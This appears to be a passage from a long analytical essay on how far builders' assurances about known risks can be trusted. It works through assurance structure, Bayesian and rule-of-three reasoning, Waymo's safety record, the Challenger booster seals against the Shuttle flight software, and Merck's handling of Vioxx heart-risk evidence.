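# How reliable technology builders' own assurances are that known risks are handled

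## What an assurance claims and how it can be judged

Companies and public agencies that build risky technology usually know about many of its dangers before those dangers harm anyone. Engineers find them in tests and write them up in memos. Someone must eventually decide whether to launch, sell or release the technology despite these dangers, and the builder then gives an assurance, which is a statement to its own managers or to the public that a known risk is adequately controlled. A known risk is a danger that people inside the organization had identified before they gave the assurance.

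Regulators and customers rely on a builder's assurances because the builder usually knows its product best, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. How far to trust these assurances is partly a factual question, and one way to investigate it is to compare what builders said with what happened afterwards, in fields as different as spaceflight, medicines, car software, social media and AI. The comparison is hard, mainly because many assurances are too vague to be right or wrong, and because a period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume.

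### The parts of an assurance

If a maker of infusion pumps said only "our pump is safe", nobody could check the claim. These bedside machines feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. To make the claim checkable, the maker would have to name the risk, in this case that the pump delivers an overdose, and the control, meaning the design feature, rule, test or monitor that should keep the risk acceptably low. Here the control could be software that caps the rate. The maker would also have to state the conditions of use (adult patients, trained nurses, a fixed list of drugs) and how much risk remains, say one overdose in 100,000 infusions. Finally, it would have to give the evidence, perhaps bench tests and a hospital trial.

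Makers can easily leave the level of remaining risk out of an assurance. Without that level, a single overdose can't show whether the assurance was wrong, because the maker can say it always expected such rare events and a critic can say the maker broke its promise.

Several industries make builders write all this down in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a *Safety Case* as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *AI safety cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists much the same contents: the operating context, the hazards and their consequences, the controls, and an account of the residual risk. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish verdicts on their own models that one can read as safety cases. Hawkins, Kelly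 and colleagues would have the builder argue separately that the system is safe and that this first argument deserves confidence. For the pump, the safety argument is that the cap prevents overdoses and that the bench tests support this. In the confidence argument, the builder has to explain why the bench tests should be trusted, for instance whether they covered a failing battery.

### Four ways an assurance fails

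The pump maker may have lied. Its tests showed that the cap stops working when the battery runs low, and it withheld the result.

The maker may have sincerely believed an assurance that was false. Nobody had tested the pump on a low battery, so the maker didn't know about the fault that gave the patient an overdose.

It may have been right about something narrower than the public heard. The evidence covered adults, the advertisement said "patients", and a hospital used the pump on newborns. Real claims are often easy to stretch in this way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury, counted together, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from the areas where Waymo operates and exclude freeways, and the company notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow. Quartz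 (2026) reported a related caution from analysts that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo publishes its limits, but a listener who concludes that its cars have "95% fewer deaths" or are "safer than people on any road" has gone beyond what the company claimed.

An assurance may also have been correct when the maker gave it but become outdated when the system changed. For example, an update may have rewritten the software that caps the rate, while the old test results stayed in the file. Waymo sensibly addresses this problem by judging readiness separately for each software release. Miles driven under an older release are evidence about a newer one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

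The boundaries are unclear in practice. A company that knows the public reads more into its assurance than it claims, and profits from this, is close to lying. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Penalties for deceit do little when a builder sincerely believes its own tests, but an outside reviewer who asks about the battery might help a great deal.

### When an assurance is informative

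Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new information, shows how much an assurance should change a listener's belief that a risk is handled. The change depends on how much more often the builder gives the assurance when the risk is handled than when it isn't. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose that, before hearing from a firm, an observer thinks a given risk is 70% likely to be handled. Out of 1,000 such risks, 700 would be handled and 300 would not. One firm gives its assurance in 95% of the handled cases and 90% of the unhandled ones, so it vouches for 665 handled risks and 270 unhandled ones. Of these 935 risks, 71% are handled, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the assurance. A second firm gives its assurance in 90% of the handled cases and 20% of the unhandled ones, so it vouches for 630 handled risks and 60 unhandled ones.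 Of these 690 risks, 91% are handled.

The same result comes faster in odds:

odds after the assurance = odds before × (how often the firm gives it when the risk is handled ÷ how often it gives it when the risk is not)

The starting odds are 7 to 3. The first firm multiplies them by about 1.06 and the second by 4.5.

This formula does not take honesty into account, so a firm that sincerely persuades itself that the risk is handled in 90% of unhandled cases is exactly as uninformative as one that lies in 90% of them. The figure that differs between the first and second firms is also the hardest to observe from outside, because it concerns cases where the risk was not under control and the firm had to choose whether to vouch for it. Launches that a builder postponed and trials that it stopped are therefore evidence about its later assurances. A firm's decision not to vouch for a product is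 also evidence. If the second firm declines, the chance that the risk is handled drops from 70% to about 23%. If the first firm declines, which it does in only 65 cases out of 1,000, the chance drops to about 54%.

### What a clean record can show

Builders often support an assurance by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far. Statisticians can use such a record to estimate how high the risk could still be. If each trial has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

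Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983 under the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged fellow surgeons to use it, because some were claiming zero deaths or zero complications in their keyhole operations. They recommend it for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out, at that level of confidence, only an injury rate above about 3%.

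For rare harms the required n becomes very large. Kalra and Paddock calculated it for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organization RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time of the report.

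Kalra and Paddock call the 275 million a lower bound, since real cars will have some fatal crashes, and they also put harder questions. All their figures assume 95% confidence:

| Miles needed to show that | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no worse than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
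| the rate lies within 20% of a given estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that estimates in the billions rest on the normal distribution, the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters little for the 11 billion figure, because one would expect about 99 deaths over that distance. It matters more for a real fleet with one death or two. The human benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 for 2025, so the 275 million figure still roughly holds.

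Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance required for a record with no deaths. However, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a fatal crash in September 2025, when a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as it was turning off the road to park. The rider landed in front of another car and later died in hospital. Counting this death raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed to match 1.09 rises to some 435 million miles. A count of only the deaths that the software caused would exclude this one, but Waymo's own comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. Either rule is defensible if the builder chooses it before looking at the results.

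None of this means Waymo's cars are dangerous. They have driven enough miles to judge injury rates, and Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for the human benchmark. Deaths alone cannot yet show how safe the cars are. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, and Waymo itself advises against using national averages because crash rates differ so much from place to place.

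The rule also depends on independence, and cars that share software can fail together. In April 2026 the driverless taxis of Apollo Go, a Chinese service, appeared to shut down across Wuhan at once, some on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. A million miles driven by a thousand identical cars may therefore provide very little evidence about a fault that occurs only on one particular day.

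One argument against using the rule of three at all is that its pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a machine fails if any of its ten parts fails, and each part has passed 300 tests without a failure. The rule gives a limit of 1% for each part, which adds up to 10% for the machine. But if the machine's true failure rate were 10%, it would be almost impossible for all 3,000 tests to pass. The correct 95% limit for the whole machine is about 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should instead combine the clean record with whatever else they know, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That seems right in principle. A new pump that differs from a proven one only in the colour of its case deserves more confidence than 300 clean tests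 alone would justify. This approach becomes a problem when the analyst works for the builder, because the builder then supplies the prior knowledge as well as the test record.

A builder can therefore seldom base an assurance about rare and grave harms on a clean record before release. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers will need other evidence, such as simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and limited pilot schemes, and that some uncertainty will remain even with this evidence.

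### Why case histories mislead

Much of what outsiders know about builders' assurances comes from disasters, because commissions investigate explosions and crashes but hardly anyone investigates an uneventful launch. This can make assurances look much less reliable than they are. Suppose builders give 1,000 assurances, 50 fail, and investigators write up 40 of the failures and 10 of the successes. Assurances would fail in 80% of the written histories but only 5% of all cases. Studies that cover a whole class of products avoid this problem but lose most of the detail about who knew what.

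Court files are also selective. Lawsuits have made many internal documents public, and these are often the only source for what a company's staff said to each other. But the plaintiff's lawyers choose documents that hurt the company, its own lawyers choose ones that help it, and neither side has any reason to show the company's ordinary correspondence.

Another problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past failure as more foreseeable than it was. After a tank explodes, investigators search its history for leaks and odd readings, and they generally find some. Whether those were warnings depends on how often leaks and odd readings occurred in tanks that never exploded, and usually nobody has counted. Similarly, an engineer's worried memo seems prescient once the worry has come true, but the same files may hold two hundred others about things that never happened.

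These distortions mostly make builders look worse than they are, but one makes them look better. A builder may give an assurance on very weak evidence, and if by luck no harm follows, nobody examines that evidence. The outcome alone is also a poor basis for judging sound assurances, because harm will sometimes follow even when the builder correctly put the risk at one in a thousand.

Five questions keep the comparison between cases reasonably fair.

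- What was known? This means known inside the organization, on the day of the assurance, with later discoveries left out.
- What was said? The exact words matter here, with their conditions, and so does the audience, since managers and the public often hear different things.
- On what evidence? An outcome measure, which tracks the harm itself, is worth more than a count of rules followed or controls installed.
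- Who could object? The best answer is someone who could make an independent check, meaning a review by people whose pay, careers and data do not depend on the builder's preferred answer. It is better still if someone held stop authority, the power to halt the trial, launch, release or test without the project's consent.
- What happened? This comes last, because whoever starts from the ending will find it hard to answer the other four as people could have answered them at the time.

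## The Space Shuttle: a sound assurance and an unsound one in the same agency

The Space Shuttle was a reusable craft that carried crews and cargo into orbit. NASA, the American space agency, flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two Shuttles with everyone aboard: Challenger, just after launch in January 1986, and Columbia, on its way back to Earth in February 2003. Before each flight, the contractors responsible for the main parts certified in writing that those parts were ready. The company that built the booster rockets and the managers of the flight software both signed such certificates. A leaking booster joint destroyed Challenger, but the software never caused the loss of a crew. Because both assurances went to the same agency about the same flights, comparing them avoids many of the differences that usually complicate comparisons between organizations.

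### How likely people at NASA thought a disaster was

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that NASA management estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the working engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

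Managers had not derived that figure from flight records. The range safety officer had used past flights to estimate the failure rate of solid-fuel rockets, the type used as boosters, and counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might get the figure below 1 in 100, but each Shuttle carried two boosters, which about doubled the risk. NASA officials answered that a crewed craft was different, because its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

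Engineers disagreed with one another about the risk, as well as with managers. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100.

Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. If the risk had been 1 in 100, the chance would have been 39%.

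For the early flights, even the engineers were probably too optimistic. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's final risk model and 30 years of flight experience to calculate what the risk had been at each stage. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce the results, which start at 1 in 12 for the first flight and then rise to about 1 in 10. A collectSPACE article reports slightly different figures, provided by NASA's safety office, of 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. According to Hamlin, the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

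If the risk was 1 in 10, the chance of NASA's 24 flights without a loss was only about 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the model is somewhat pessimistic. The model also includes what engineers learned from both accidents. Benjamin and colleagues tried to remove that knowledge, and they estimate that a thorough analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true level, or roughly 1 in 50. Given what people knew then, the engineers' 1 in 100 was a reasonable guess, but the managers' 1 in 100,000 was not. The clean record didn't support the managers' figure either, since 24 flights without a loss rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight, at 95% confidence.

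### The booster seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the company. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty protected the rings from the heat. The history of these seals comes mainly from *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

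Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to tighten the joint, but in a 1977 test, before the Shuttle had flown, the joint opened slightly and squeezed the rings less. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. In a 1978 memo written for his branch chief, he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". A second memo followed in 1979. Investigators found no reply to either.

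On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of a ring that the designers had never expected it to touch. Nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure would kill the crew. NASA's own rules required a backup, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several of them continued to assume that the second ring would work in nearly all cases.

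Two more joints burned on a flight in February 1984, and this time Thiokol produced a justification. It had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. The calculation used a formula that Feynman considered little more than a curve drawn through scattered points, some of them twice as high as the curve. Officials also spoke of a "safety factor of three", because the erosion on one flight had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the designer didn't mean the beam to crack at all.

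Meanwhile, one of the controls was making the damage more common. Technicians tested each assembled joint for leaks by pumping in air, and NASA raised the pressure to make sure the putty wasn't hiding a bad seal. The air blew holes in the putty, and on the next flight hot gas shot through them toward the rings. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% after one pressure increase and to 88% after another. Both Thiokol and Marshall knew of the connection and kept the higher pressure.

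The joint problems got worse in 1985. In January a Shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far, and soot "black just like coal" got past the first ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". By the top-level review, an 18-page briefing was down to one page and no longer mentioned temperature. In April the first ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all. It lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the second ring began to burn.

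Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until someone resolved the problem or justified the next flight. He then waived it six times in a row. In Thiokol's tests that spring, a squeezed ring at 50°F had not sprung back into contact with the metal after ten minutes. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to a vice president in July that without immediate action the company risked "losing a flight". In August Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the seals needed fixing but that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. By December Thiokol was asking NASA to close the item in its problem-tracking system, though the problem remained unsolved. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

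### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F for Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers asked for a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reconstructs the discussion from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been at any previous launch.

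George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager in the room then told Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Four managers decided without the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launch.

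Lund later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready. This time the lack of proof counted in favour of launching, and when Marshall asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't.

He had more evidence than he knew. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, and these had taken place in warm weather as well as cold. Among all 24 flights, the joints between segments had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. The four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones by chance only about once in 300 times. Hindsight makes this comparison look a little stronger than it is. If the nozzle joints in the Presidential Commission's flight-by-flight list are also counted, ten of the 20 warmer flights had damage, and the pattern is much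 weaker. But nobody at Thiokol or NASA had done either count.

No one at the meeting had the job of taking the engineers' side, either. *The Silent Safety Program*, from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, notes that nobody thought to invite a safety representative. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his own level, and the officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard that Thiokol had first advised against it. The joint that failed the next morning was at about 31°F.

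### Normalization of deviance or a gamble

The best-known explanation is in the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which argues that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that this was the problem. Each time the rings burned, engineers analysed the damage, found a reason to accept it and recorded the reason in the prescribed way. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed them. In this account, schedule pressure mattered mainly because people had absorbed it into their idea of good engineering. Reports also lost detail as they moved upwards, so senior managers saw a series of resolved issues.

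The rival interpretation is that managers knew the seals were dangerous and gambled. Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, and the Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's view as that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. If they should have known but didn't, they were not gambling.

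There is fairly good evidence that many of these managers were not knowingly gambling, because they did not believe the odds were bad. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint himself. Even Boisjoly testified that test results had given him some comfort about flying in normal temperatures. Much of the other testimony came from people with reputations to protect, but Feynman also found the same loosening of standards in the main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident and had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Under the original rule, NASA would certify a part for half the time that two samples had run without failing. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds and argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke. People had adjusted the rule until the hardware met it, and nobody seems to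 have been knowingly gambling on the blades.

Vaughan's account fits events less well from the middle of 1985. By then the erosion of one ring had exceeded the calculated maximum, and Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to Mulloy that this should have made him doubt the analysis for the other joints too. On the night before the launch, the engineers warned of the danger, and their managers overruled them under pressure from the company's main customer. The managers' decision looks more like a choice than a habit, although habit had made it easier.

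For anyone relying on the assurance, the difference between the two readings matters little. Between 1981 and 1986 the evidence about the seals worsened at least four times, and each time the verdict was that the Shuttle could fly, so people who heard that verdict could learn very little from it.

### The flight software

According to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), the Shuttle's main computers throttled the engines, fired the steering jets and guided the landing. A bad software error could therefore have killed a crew as surely as a leaking seal. A division of IBM wrote the programs under contract. *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, by Spector and Gifford, introduces the division as responsible for supplying "error-free" software, a promise at least as ambitious as 1 in 100,000.

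The difference was in how the group checked its work. Feynman describes programmers testing each new line of code, then whole modules, then larger combinations, up to the complete system of more than 250,000 lines. A separate verification group then treated the programmers as adversaries and tested the software as if it were a customer. This group treated any error it found as very serious, even though the error had harmed nobody, and studied how it had arisen to prevent similar ones. Changes were expensive because each required extensive testing. Managers had suggested cutting the tests because the software was doing so well. Feynman replied that they should save money by requesting fewer changes.

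He estimated that this final verification had found about six errors in the whole history of the software. That is a very low number, but it leaves out the errors that got past those testers. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how a very small error stopped the backup computer from starting up alongside the other four about 20 minutes before the first Shuttle was due to launch. NASA postponed the flight. According to *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012), an error from the satellite navigation system corrupted the main software during a mission in 1998, and the crew came home safely.

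The group also recorded when each error that could have destroyed the Shuttle had entered the software and when someone found it (Orr, 2015). It focused on errors in versions already released to a test laboratory and to the crew's training simulator. Most of these errors posed no risk to a crew, because the versions were released before verification was complete, but they helped the group search for others. A reliable error rate is harder to get. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), who studied 22 releases of the software, point out that some of the usual measures do not work when one version is developed from another.

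The flight record can't show whether this assurance was sound or merely lucky. By the rule of three, 135 flights without a loss due to software show only that the risk per flight was probably below about 1 in 45. The stronger evidence is that the group looked hard for its own errors, found few, and treated those as a reason to look for more. Feynman's praise is also limited as evidence, because he learned about the software during a short visit, from the people responsible for it, at a time when everyone knew which part of the Shuttle had failed.

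### What differed between the two groups

Both groups worked for contractors, and both sometimes flew with known faults. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes waivers for known software errors, including at least three on a single mission. Whether a waiver is a sign of a bad assurance depends on how well people understand the fault. Programmers can often work out which conditions trigger an error and keep the crew away from them. Thiokol and Marshall never understood why some joints burned and others didn't, so they couldn't tell which flights to avoid.

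The software group also had people whose job was to find faults. Thiokol had people who found faults too, several of them very skilled, but they reported to managers whose job was to deliver boosters. Hardy had promised not to launch over Thiokol's objection, so for a few hours the company could in effect stop the launch, but it gave up that power to please the customer. Social scientists who study highly reliable organizations disagree about which of these arrangements matters most, and these two cases cannot settle the question.

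The comparison is to a large extent unfair, because software is much cheaper to test than a rocket. Programmers can run a simulated launch again and again, and a crash in the simulator costs nothing, whereas each full-scale booster test uses up a load of fuel and may wreck the hardware. No affordable number of firings could have shown that the boosters were as safe as the managers claimed, but that was a reason to claim less. Some of the most useful evidence about the seals was also cheap. The test at 50°F needed only some rubber and a laboratory press, and the comparison of damage with temperature needed records that NASA already had. Thiokol and Marshall disagreed for years about how far the joint opened. In August 1985 they agreed to settle it with a joint test, which was still unfinished when Challenger flew.

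Cost also doesn't explain a smaller case that Feynman found, involving temperature sensors that supplied data to the same computers. Engineers noticed that certain sensors sometimes failed, but eighteen months later NASA was still using them and they were still failing. NASA then had to call off a launch because two failed at the same time. It used one of the unreliable sensors again on a later flight.

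## Vioxx and torcetrapib: two drugs and two monitoring boards

Drug companies test medicines in randomized trials, which assign patients by chance to the new drug or to something else. While a trial is running, hardly anyone knows which patients are taking what. The usual exception is a data and safety monitoring board, a small committee that compares the groups as results come in and can advise the company to stop. Merck and Pfizer each tested a drug that they knew beforehand might harm the heart. In 1999, the board for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx let it run to its end, although patients on Vioxx were having more heart trouble than the others, and Merck went on selling the drug for almost five years. In December 2006, another board advised Pfizer to stop a trial of its cholesterol drug torcetrapib, and Pfizer abandoned the drug at once.

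### Why Merck suspected that Vioxx could cause clots

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 helps produce pain and inflammation. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so taking these drugs for a long time can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block COX-2 but not COX-1.

Both enzymes also affect clotting. COX-1 makes thromboxane, which causes platelets, the cells that start a clot, to clump together. COX-2 helps make prostacyclin, which keeps platelets apart and widens blood vessels. A drug that lowers prostacyclin without lowering thromboxane could therefore raise the risk of clots, and so of heart attacks and strokes.

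Before Merck began selling Vioxx, it had evidence that the drug reduced prostacyclin. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) describes a study that Merck sponsored in 1996 and 1997, in which Vioxx roughly halved the traces of prostacyclin in healthy volunteers' urine. The academics who ran the study softened their interpretation at Merck's request. Krumholz and his colleagues had seen Merck's internal emails because they had worked for plaintiffs suing the company.

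*How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes a February 1997 exchange about whether patients in a planned trial should be allowed aspirin, which prevents clots. Briggs Morrison of Merck warned that without it "you will get more thrombotic events and kill the drug". His colleague Alise Reicin suggested leaving out patients with heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". Berman treats this as proof that Merck knew Vioxx was dangerous, but Morrison's stated reason was the absence of COX-1 inhibition, so he may have meant only that the older drugs prevent some clots and Vioxx doesn't. Reicin's suggestion is hard to excuse either way, because it would have made a real difference harder to see.

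Merck checked whether Vioxx caused clots. Its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, included trials of about 5,400 arthritis patients. Those on Vioxx had clots 0.92 times as often as those on older painkillers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the trials could not rule out an increase of two thirds. In 1998 the company set up panels of outside specialists to judge every suspected clot in later trials without knowing which drug the patient had taken. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999.

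### The VIGOR trial

Merck wanted the FDA to remove the standard ulcer warning from Vioxx's label, so it ran a large trial called VIGOR to support the change. *VIOXX Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)* (2001), the company's briefing for the FDA's outside advisers, describes the design. Investigators assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months. The dose of Vioxx was 50 milligrams a day, twice the maximum Merck recommended for long-term use. The trial excluded patients who needed aspirin for their hearts.

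Patients on Vioxx had 54% fewer ulcers, bleeds and similar stomach events than patients on naproxen, as Merck had hoped. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, a relative risk of 5.00 (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 20.13). If the two drugs were equally safe for the heart, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 650 trials. The outside panels confirmed heart attacks, strokes or other serious clots in 45 patients on Vioxx and 19 on naproxen.

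The case for Vioxx was that it was safer overall, so the stomach and clot results need to be considered together. The rates in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a later Merck briefing, imply about 16 serious stomach complications on Vioxx and 37 on naproxen. The Vioxx group therefore had about 21 fewer of these complications, but 26 more patients with serious clots. Naproxen looks like the better drug for the people in this trial at this dose.

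### What Merck said about the result

On 9 March 2000, Edward Scolnick, who ran Merck's research laboratories, wrote to colleagues that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and that the effect was "mechanism based as we worried it was". By "mechanism based" he meant that the harm came from the same action on COX-2 that relieved the pain.

Merck announced the preliminary results that month, including the difference between the groups, and sent them to the FDA. It said that naproxen had protected patients' hearts and that Vioxx had not affected them. Later press releases went further and claimed that Vioxx had a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about one of these releases, calling that claim "simply incomprehensible" given the heart attacks in VIGOR.

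Merck's sales staff gave doctors even stronger assurances. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo by a Democratic congressman based on over 20,000 pages of Merck's documents, describes a "Cardiovascular Card" that they showed to physicians. The card suggested that Vioxx might be 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs, but it left out VIGOR and used data that the FDA thought unsuitable for judging safety. In February 2001 the FDA's advisers voted that doctors should be told about the heart findings. Merck then ordered its more than 3,000 representatives not to bring up VIGOR, and to tell any doctor who asked, "I cannot discuss the study with you." Waxman had no comparable documents from other companies, so he couldn't tell whether such tactics were unusual.

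Scolnick never treated the naproxen explanation as settled. In January 2001 he wrote to Merck's chief executive that it was "IMPOSSIBLE TO PROVE" that naproxen accounted for the whole difference. That August, Morrison called the company's analysis "wishful thinking".

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

The explanation was reasonable as a hypothesis. At the dose used in VIGOR, naproxen stops platelets clumping almost completely from one pill to the next, much as aspirin does, whereas ibuprofen's effect fades between doses. Patients on naproxen in VIGOR had two to three and a half times as many nosebleeds and bruises as those on Vioxx. Two other painkillers with a similar effect on platelets had also prevented heart attacks in trials, though Reicin could find only one of these trials when she searched in March 2000. Nobody had tested naproxen itself against a placebo to see whether it prevented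 heart attacks.

Merck's best evidence came from its other trials. In two studies of elderly people with Alzheimer's disease or mild memory loss, patients on 25 milligrams of Vioxx had clots 0.85 times as often as those on placebo (confidence interval 0.53 to 1.35). When Merck pooled all its trials in September 2000, Vioxx looked worse than naproxen but no worse than placebo or other painkillers. Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably have doubted that 25 milligrams doubled the risk.

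The main problem with the naproxen explanation was the size of the effect in VIGOR. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks. In the four aspirin trials that Berman cites, aspirin prevented about 30%. Chance might have exaggerated the difference, but even at the low end of the interval, a ratio of 1.68, naproxen would have prevented 40%. If naproxen worked exactly as well as aspirin, Vioxx would still have multiplied heart attacks by about 3.5. Merck preferred to compare all clots, for which the interval is closer to aspirin's effect. That comparison makes the naproxen explanation possible, but Merck went further and concluded that the "weight of the evidence" favoured it.

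The dose was another weak point. In the trials that included both 25 and 50 milligrams, Merck counted 6 patients with clots on the lower dose and 11 on the higher, in slightly less patient time, so the rate doubled. Merck reported that the data did not support an effect of dose, but 17 cases could hardly have shown one or ruled one out.

Later research found little of the protective effect that naproxen would have needed to explain the Vioxx results. The ADAPT Research Group, in *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events*, cites a combined analysis of eleven observational studies in which people taking naproxen had 0.86 times the usual risk. It also cites several newer studies in which their risk was moderately raised.

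A long trial of Vioxx against placebo, with heart attacks and strokes as its main outcome, could have settled whether the drug caused them. Doctors can't ethically leave people with painful arthritis on a placebo for years, so Merck needed other patients. It rejected people with acute heart disease, partly because they were too ill to risk the drug's other side effects and partly because they would all be taking aspirin, which might mask the harm. It chose instead to combine three placebo-controlled trials, with more than 25,000 patients in all, in people at risk of cancer or being treated for it. These are good reasons for the design, but they don't explain why Merck took until October 2002, 31 months after VIGOR, to finish the plan. The third trial started in 2003.

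Berman gives another reason, relying on New York Times reporters who saw internal documents. In 2000, Merck staff discussed a dedicated heart study but saw no "compelling marketing need" for one and worried about what starting it would imply. If that account is right, Merck treated the lack of proof as reassurance while it had a commercial reason not to look for any.

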